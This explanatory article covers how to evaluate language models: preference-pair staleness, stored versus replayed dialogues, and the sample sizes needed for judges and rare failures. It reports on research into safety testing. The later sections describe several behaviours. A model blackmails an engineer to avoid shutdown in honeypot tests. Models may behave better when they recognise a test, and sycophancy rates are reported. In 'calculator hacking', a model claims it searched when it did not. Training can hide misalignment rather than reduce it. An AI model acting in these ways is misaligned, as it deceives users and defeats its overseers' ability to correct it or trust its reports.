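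The developer therefore also needs judgements of the model's own answers. Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose checkpoints by win rate is sound, but small samples make win rates imprecise. A developer who measures two checkpoints separately against a fixed opponent needs about 1,570 judgements per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop between them. Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes about 780 judgements to have the same chance of detecting that the newer one wins 45% of the time instead of 50%.

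Testing many checkpoints and choosing the highest scorer also tends to overstate that checkpoint's quality. If ten equally good checkpoints each get 500 judgements, the highest scorer will appear about 3.4 points better than it is. Retesting that checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias.

*EvalStop* (2026) automatically stops a training run when its scores on a downstream evaluation decline, regardless of the loss or reward model score. In simulations, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, compared with 77% for a rival rule, StopAt-0.65. When 20% of runs were exploiting their reward model, at least 89% of the runs EvalStop stopped were doing so. These results are a reason to try the method, but they don't show how well it works in real training, where the evaluation may have the same biases as the reward model.

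### Refreshing the pairs

If the offline score keeps improving while judged quality levels off or falls at two or more successive checks, the stored pairs no longer describe the model well enough to guide its training. The developer can go back to the best checkpoint, sample new responses from it, have them labelled and resume training. *SVSR* (2026), which trains models to check their own reasoning about images, collects new pairs on a schedule. The current policy writes several answers, a stronger model judges them, and the clearest comparisons become the new pairs.

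The data don't need to be refreshed constantly. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* varied how often the policy generated new responses. In every run, including the offline one, the first responses came from the starting model, so the comparison mainly tests how quickly the data become outdated as the policy changes.

| New responses | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
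|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | unstable in chat training |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | not reported | 78.7% |
| Every update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, data up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh data. In chat, training at that interval was too unstable, partly because 32 updates already made a full pass through the prompts. The right interval depends on how fast the policy changes, so these numbers don't necessarily apply to other runs.

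The source of the labels also matters. Before refreshing the preference pairs, a developer can have the reward model and a more trusted judge score the current model's answers. If both scores are falling, new pairs should help. If the reward model's score is rising while the trusted judge's falls, new pairs labelled by that reward model will repeat its mistake, and the developer needs new human labels or a better judge. In the chat runs, for example, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during training. The group therefore chose checkpoints by their length-corrected reward on 470 held-out prompts.

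Some training methods also replace the reference model when they refresh the data. KL(π‖π_ref) then drops back to zero, although the policy is no closer to the responses that people originally labelled. The developer should keep the original reference model and continue to measure the policy's distance from it.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure quality even on fresh pairs, but the labels on those pairs can be used to measure it. If each pair compares a response from the current model with one from a fixed opponent, the model's win rate is the share of pairs in which its response is preferred.

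## What does this mean for trusting alignment evaluations?

A safety evaluation estimates how often a model does something, such as refusing a dangerous request or deceiving a user. This frequency is an average over the model's own behaviour, so the estimate can go wrong in the same three ways as an estimated win rate: the evaluator can measure the wrong quantity, use the wrong distribution or rely on an imperfect judge.

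### What fixed responses cannot reveal

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Behrooz Razeghi argues that written principles rarely settle a case on their own. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" can conflict, and some requests are too vague for either to decide. A model might respond to such a request by asking what the user means, answering tentatively, refusing, or offering a limited alternative. How often it does each shows how it applies the principles in practice. You can't measure these frequencies from a dataset of prompts, fixed pairs of answers and labels, because the answers didn't come from the model.

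The earlier three-response example illustrates this if y₁ is a clarifying question, y₂ a refusal and y₃ a reckless answer. Policies A and B get the same score on the stored pair, but A asks for clarification 60% of the time and B only 3%.

Razeghi formalises the argument by comparing two risks. With ℓ(x, y) for how misaligned a response is, on a scale from 0 to L, and μ for the source of the stored responses, they are

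$$R_{\mathrm{gen}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\mathrm{disc}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

The expression for R_disc is meant to describe an audit on fixed responses, but π doesn't appear on its right-hand side. The loss depends only on the prompt and the response, and μ doesn't change with the model under test, so R_disc is the same for every model, harmless or dangerous. Real audits on fixed responses give different models different scores because they use each model's likelihoods or choices. To describe them, the loss would also have to depend on the model, and then Razeghi's bound on the gap between the two risks would no longer apply, since it assumes the same loss for both risks.

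The formalism fits an evaluator who assumes that a new model's responses will fail as often as an old model's did. For preference pairs, the conclusion depends instead on the simpler, correct point that the pairs contain no samples from the model being evaluated.

The bound is also twice as large as it needs to be for a loss that is never negative. At a total variation distance of 0.5, it allows any gap, whereas the tight version limits the gap to half the maximum loss. For losses between −L and L, Razeghi proves that the worst-case gap equals the bound, so that gap is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So no fixed dataset can replace a model's own responses for every possible measure of harm, although one might do so for a particular measure.

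### Who wrote the text?

Evaluations differ in how much of the text the tested model writes.

| Type of evaluation | What the tested model writes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-scored or multiple-choice items | Nothing, or the letter of an option | The prompt and all the answers |
| Stored dialogues that the model continues | The next reply | The user's messages and the earlier replies |
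| Full conversations | All the assistant's replies | The opening situation and a real or simulated user |

A single prompt with a newly generated reply is a complete one-turn conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn benchmarks, calls an evaluation static if the model's replies can't influence what comes next. By that definition, most benchmarks in the widely used MT-Bench family are static, even though they have several turns.

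Some designs fall between the last two rows. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays the user's recorded messages while varying the assistant's side of the conversation. This isolates the effect of the assistant's earlier replies, but it leaves out how a user would have reacted to different replies.

### Picking an answer and writing one

A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. *SDGO* (2025) tested whether models could identify harmful requests and whether they responded to them safely. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified 100% of the requests as harmful but responded safely to only 21% of them. An evaluator who used only the classification task would have called the model perfectly safe. The error would have come mainly from measuring whether the model recognises harm instead of whether it declines to cause it.

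Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that they can force a model to take a position it would otherwise avoid. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. The *stated* ranking came from asking each model which of two values mattered more, and the *revealed* ranking came from having it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between the two.

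When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its stated values and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about its stated values and the researchers excluded those answers. When the dilemmas offered neutral options too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models. So an evaluator could report that a model's choices match its stated values or that they don't, depending on which answers the evaluation allows.

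In the stated part, models chose the neutral options between 48% and 100% of the time. "Depends" is close to the request for clarification that Razeghi has in mind, and a forced choice removes it. So few firm choices remained in the last condition that the rankings may be mostly noise, so their low correlations don't prove that the models' values are inconsistent. Even the revealed ranking comes from choices between two prewritten actions, so none of the three conditions measures what a model does when it can write anything.

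The format can also change which model looks best. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models with questions about gender in closed, rating-scale and open-ended formats, and changing the format often reversed the models' ranking. A ranking of only three models reverses easily, but a developer choosing among three candidates would still have picked a different one.

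### Continuing another model's conversation

Stored dialogues come closer to real use because the tested model writes the reply that the judge scores. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from tests on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests used single messages, conversations of several turns, and real conversations between users and older Claude models, which the tested model continued. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately. The single-message figures are for requests that involve a clear risk.

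| Model | Single messages | Conversations of several turns | Stored dialogues continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

On single messages, the three models score within 1.5 points of one another. In longer conversations the gap between the best and the worst is 30 points, and on stored dialogues it is 55. The tests also use different scenarios and criteria, so conversation length isn't the only difference between them. Still, someone who saw only the single-message scores could hardly have predicted that Opus 4.1 would handle longer conversations so much worse.

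Anthropic describes the stored dialogues as the harder test, since some of the older replies were poor and the new model has to correct for them. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did worse on it than in the other conversations, but Opus 4.5 did slightly better. Anthropic notes that the test measures recovery from another model's mistakes, not how likely the new model is to respond well from the start.

The two methods suggested very different levels of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In audits where another Claude model played the user for dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower (better) than Opus 4.1. When they continued older conversations, they corrected course only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time, respectively. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive. Anthropic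 also didn't specifically choose conversations with bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct.

Models sometimes recognise that they didn't write the earlier replies in a stored dialogue, so Anthropic's explanation that these dialogues are difficult because the model reads the replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them doesn't always hold. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the assistant's side of conversations about harmless preferences, such as the choice between independent games and blockbusters. When the text contradicted Opus 4.5's usual preference and they asked whether the model had written it, Opus 4.5 correctly disowned it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. With a stronger prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

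A model can also react to inserted text without recognising that it was inserted. When the group inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own. This matters for tests that start a model partway through misconduct and check whether it continues. In one such test, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns 88% of the time. A model that stops in such a test might have continued if the misconduct had been its own. The group had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly by itself, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its real misconduct.

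Stored dialogues seem more reliable for judging which of two models is safer than for estimating either model's actual failure rate. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. The models replied to 969 opening messages and continued 229 stored ChatGPT conversations. Violation rates were higher in the continued conversations, but the differences between models were similar, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra had the two lowest rates in both tests. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark of general ability in conversation, likewise reports that using a weaker model's replies as the history changes the scores but usually not the rankings.

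### How mismatch builds up over turns

A small difference between two models at the start of a conversation can change the rest of it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small mistake. A real student would point it out or become confused, and the tutor would then be in a conversation unlike any in its training data, which contains only expert tutoring.

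They prove a bound on the effect. Let J be the expected total score over a conversation of H turns, with each turn scored between −R and R. Let εᵢ be the average distance between the two models' replies at turn i, given the same history, where the distance is twice the total variation. Then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\mu)| \;\le\; R\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

In a conversation of H turns, a difference in the opening reply counts H times because it can affect every turn. The count falls by one with each later reply, down to one for the last. If the distance is ε at every turn, the weighted sum is εH(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the conversation's length.

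For example, if two models' replies to the same history have a total variation distance of 0.01, and each reply is scored from 0 to 1, their average scores can differ by at most 0.01 at the first turn and 0.10 at the tenth, or 0.55 in total over ten turns. (The theorem gives 1.1 because it allows for negative scores.) Having the new model write the tenth reply in a stored dialogue removes only 0.01 of the 0.10 limit for that turn. The other 0.09 comes from the history.

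These are upper bounds, and the real effect may not grow at all. After ordinary preference training, two models' replies to the same message may hardly overlap. The bound then reaches its maximum at the first turn and is uninformative about later turns.

Generating full conversations removes the mismatch in the assistant's replies but can introduce one in the user's replies if the user is simulated. The group proves the same bound for this case, with the simulator's error at each turn in place of εᵢ. In their example, a real user would reject a badly flawed edit to a document, while a simulated user might praise it. A model could then appear helpful for ten turns because the simulated user didn't object to its first reply.

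### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested how well continued dialogues predict a model's behaviour after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real replies, so the group could compare each forecast with the outcome. The study covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and about 1.3 million conversations.

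The group compared this method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and challenging prompts in 7. Three of the five extra successes concern extremist content, for which no model had failed on any challenging prompt, so those prompts could not predict a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replayed conversations predicted the direction in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

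The new model wrote its own replies in both tests, so the choice of prompts, rather than old responses, explains why the challenging prompts were worse at predicting real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for instance, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts, which were chosen for their difficulty, but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real use.

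A much simpler forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted the real rate more accurately than this assumption did in 11 of the 20 categories, but was no better on average by the measure the group had chosen in advance. Among categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replaying was more accurate in 8 of 11. Replaying is therefore most useful when behaviour has changed, which is also when an evaluator most needs a forecast.

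The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Any error that remained had to come from differences between the test environment and the real product, and these differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, forecasts made from GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one made no meaningful difference.

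Old conversation histories therefore did limited damage here, despite the theory that mismatch accumulates. But these were successive models from one developer, with similar products and many of the same users, and most conversations may have gone similarly with either model. The result might not hold for a model that can do new things.

Accurate forecasts are also little evidence that the grader is accurate. If the grader missed half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the real rate was twice as high.

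Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. When the group asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, in which case even fresh responses come from a different distribution from the one users see.

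### No failures in 3,000 responses

For serious harms, the evaluator often has a set of responses with no failures instead of an average score. Suppose an old model wrote 3,000 responses and a perfect judge found no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the old model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

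How much does this tell us about a new model? Let A be the set of responses that count as failures. Applying the chi-squared bound to the failure rate, with a divergence of 2 nats and the lognormal model, gives

$$\pi(A) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mu(A)\,\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)\big)} = \sqrt{0.001\times e^{4}} \approx 0.23$$

So the record that bounded the old model's failure rate at 0.1% bounds the new model's only at 23%. The table shows how this bound changes with the divergence. The chi-squared bound is somewhat loose, so the table also gives the exact worst case for normal log-weights. In that case, the failures are the responses that have become most over-represented. The last column drops the assumption of normal log-weights and uses only the fact that sorting responses into failures and non-failures can't increase the KL divergence.

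| KL(π‖μ) (nats) | Exact worst case, lognormal | Chi-squared bound, lognormal | Limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 13% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 8.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 23% | 39% |
| 5 | 53% | no limit | 80% |

If 3,000 fresh responses from the new model also contain no failures, the limit returns to 0.1%. Under the chi-squared bound, the same assurance at 2 nats would take about 160 million old responses without a failure. Two nats is also a small divergence for whole responses. Song and colleagues measured 45 nats after DPO on short summaries.

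The new model's real failure rate could easily be lower than the old one's, especially if its training targeted those failures. But the old responses can't show this, because they include no failures whose likelihood can be checked under the new model.

Tests on fresh samples can miss failures too. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds with a frequency above about 0.003%. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For such rare failures, OpenAI still recommends traditional tests that target a particular risk.

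### Fresh answers to the wrong prompts

A new model's failure rate in use can differ from an old model's rate on a test for two reasons. With ρ for the distribution of test prompts and ρ′ for the prompts the model will meet in use, the difference splits into two parts:

$$V_{\rho'}(\pi) - V_{\rho}(\mu) = \underbrace{V_{\rho}(\pi)-V_{\rho}(\mu)}_{\text{change in responses}} + \underbrace{V_{\rho'}(\pi)-V_{\rho}(\pi)}_{\text{change in prompts}}$$

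Running the new model on the test prompts measures V_ρ(π) directly, which removes the error caused by the change in responses. However many responses the evaluator samples, the error caused by the change in prompts remains.

Training can make that second error larger. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

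The group generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. This reduced the misbehaviour rate, averaged over three honeypot tests, only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

Training on these scenarios almost eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypot tests but did not reduce it in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model wrote its own responses in all of these tests, so stale data can't explain the disagreement. The training changed the model's behaviour on prompts like those in the honeypot tests and left it much the same elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing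 it much in general.

Training on quite different prompts worked better. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Training on this dataset matched the best honeypot result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did best in the separate audit. This model's low honeypot score is better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because its training never used prompts like those in the test.

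Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It trained on synthetic honeypots and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. The separate audit also covers a finite set of scenarios, and the group acknowledges that it can't rule out harmful behaviour that none of the tests cover.

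Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, so the test can no longer distinguish between these models. Anthropic has since run new simulated scenarios on models from six developers to look for other failures, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

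Prompts can also go out of date without any training on the test. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The new models again wrote the replies, but the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Outside researchers without access to a company's logs may well accept this moderate loss of accuracy.

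### How many labels does it take to check the judge?

With fresh responses to suitable prompts, the judge is the remaining source of error. Landesberg and Narayan's audit uses human labels to check the judge's average error on the new model's responses. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average error of δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is

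$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 7.85\left(\frac{0.3}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 280$$

for σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is affordable for most developers. An error of 0.1 takes only about 70 labels, but an error of 0.02 takes nearly 1,800, because halving the error quadruples the number of labels. With 50 labels, the audit would reliably detect an error of about 0.12, and with 200 labels, one of about 0.06.

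Comparing two models takes more labelled responses than evaluating one. If a judge overrates both models by the same amount, the difference between their scores doesn't change, so the evaluator needs to know whether the judge's average error differs between them. To detect a difference of 0.05 with the same reliability, people would have to label about 565 responses from each model. The evaluator should also repeat the check after further training, because the labels measure the judge's error only on the responses the model was writing at the time.

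A judge's average error is a poor measure of whether it catches rare failures. If one response in a thousand is dangerous and the judge misses every one, its average error is only 0.001. The evaluator has to look for the failures themselves, and missed failures take more work to find than false alarms. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses. People can read all 1,000 and remove the false alarms. Any failures the judge missed are among the other 99,000. Even if people label 3,000 of those at random and find nothing wrong, there could still be about 99 undetected dangerous responses.
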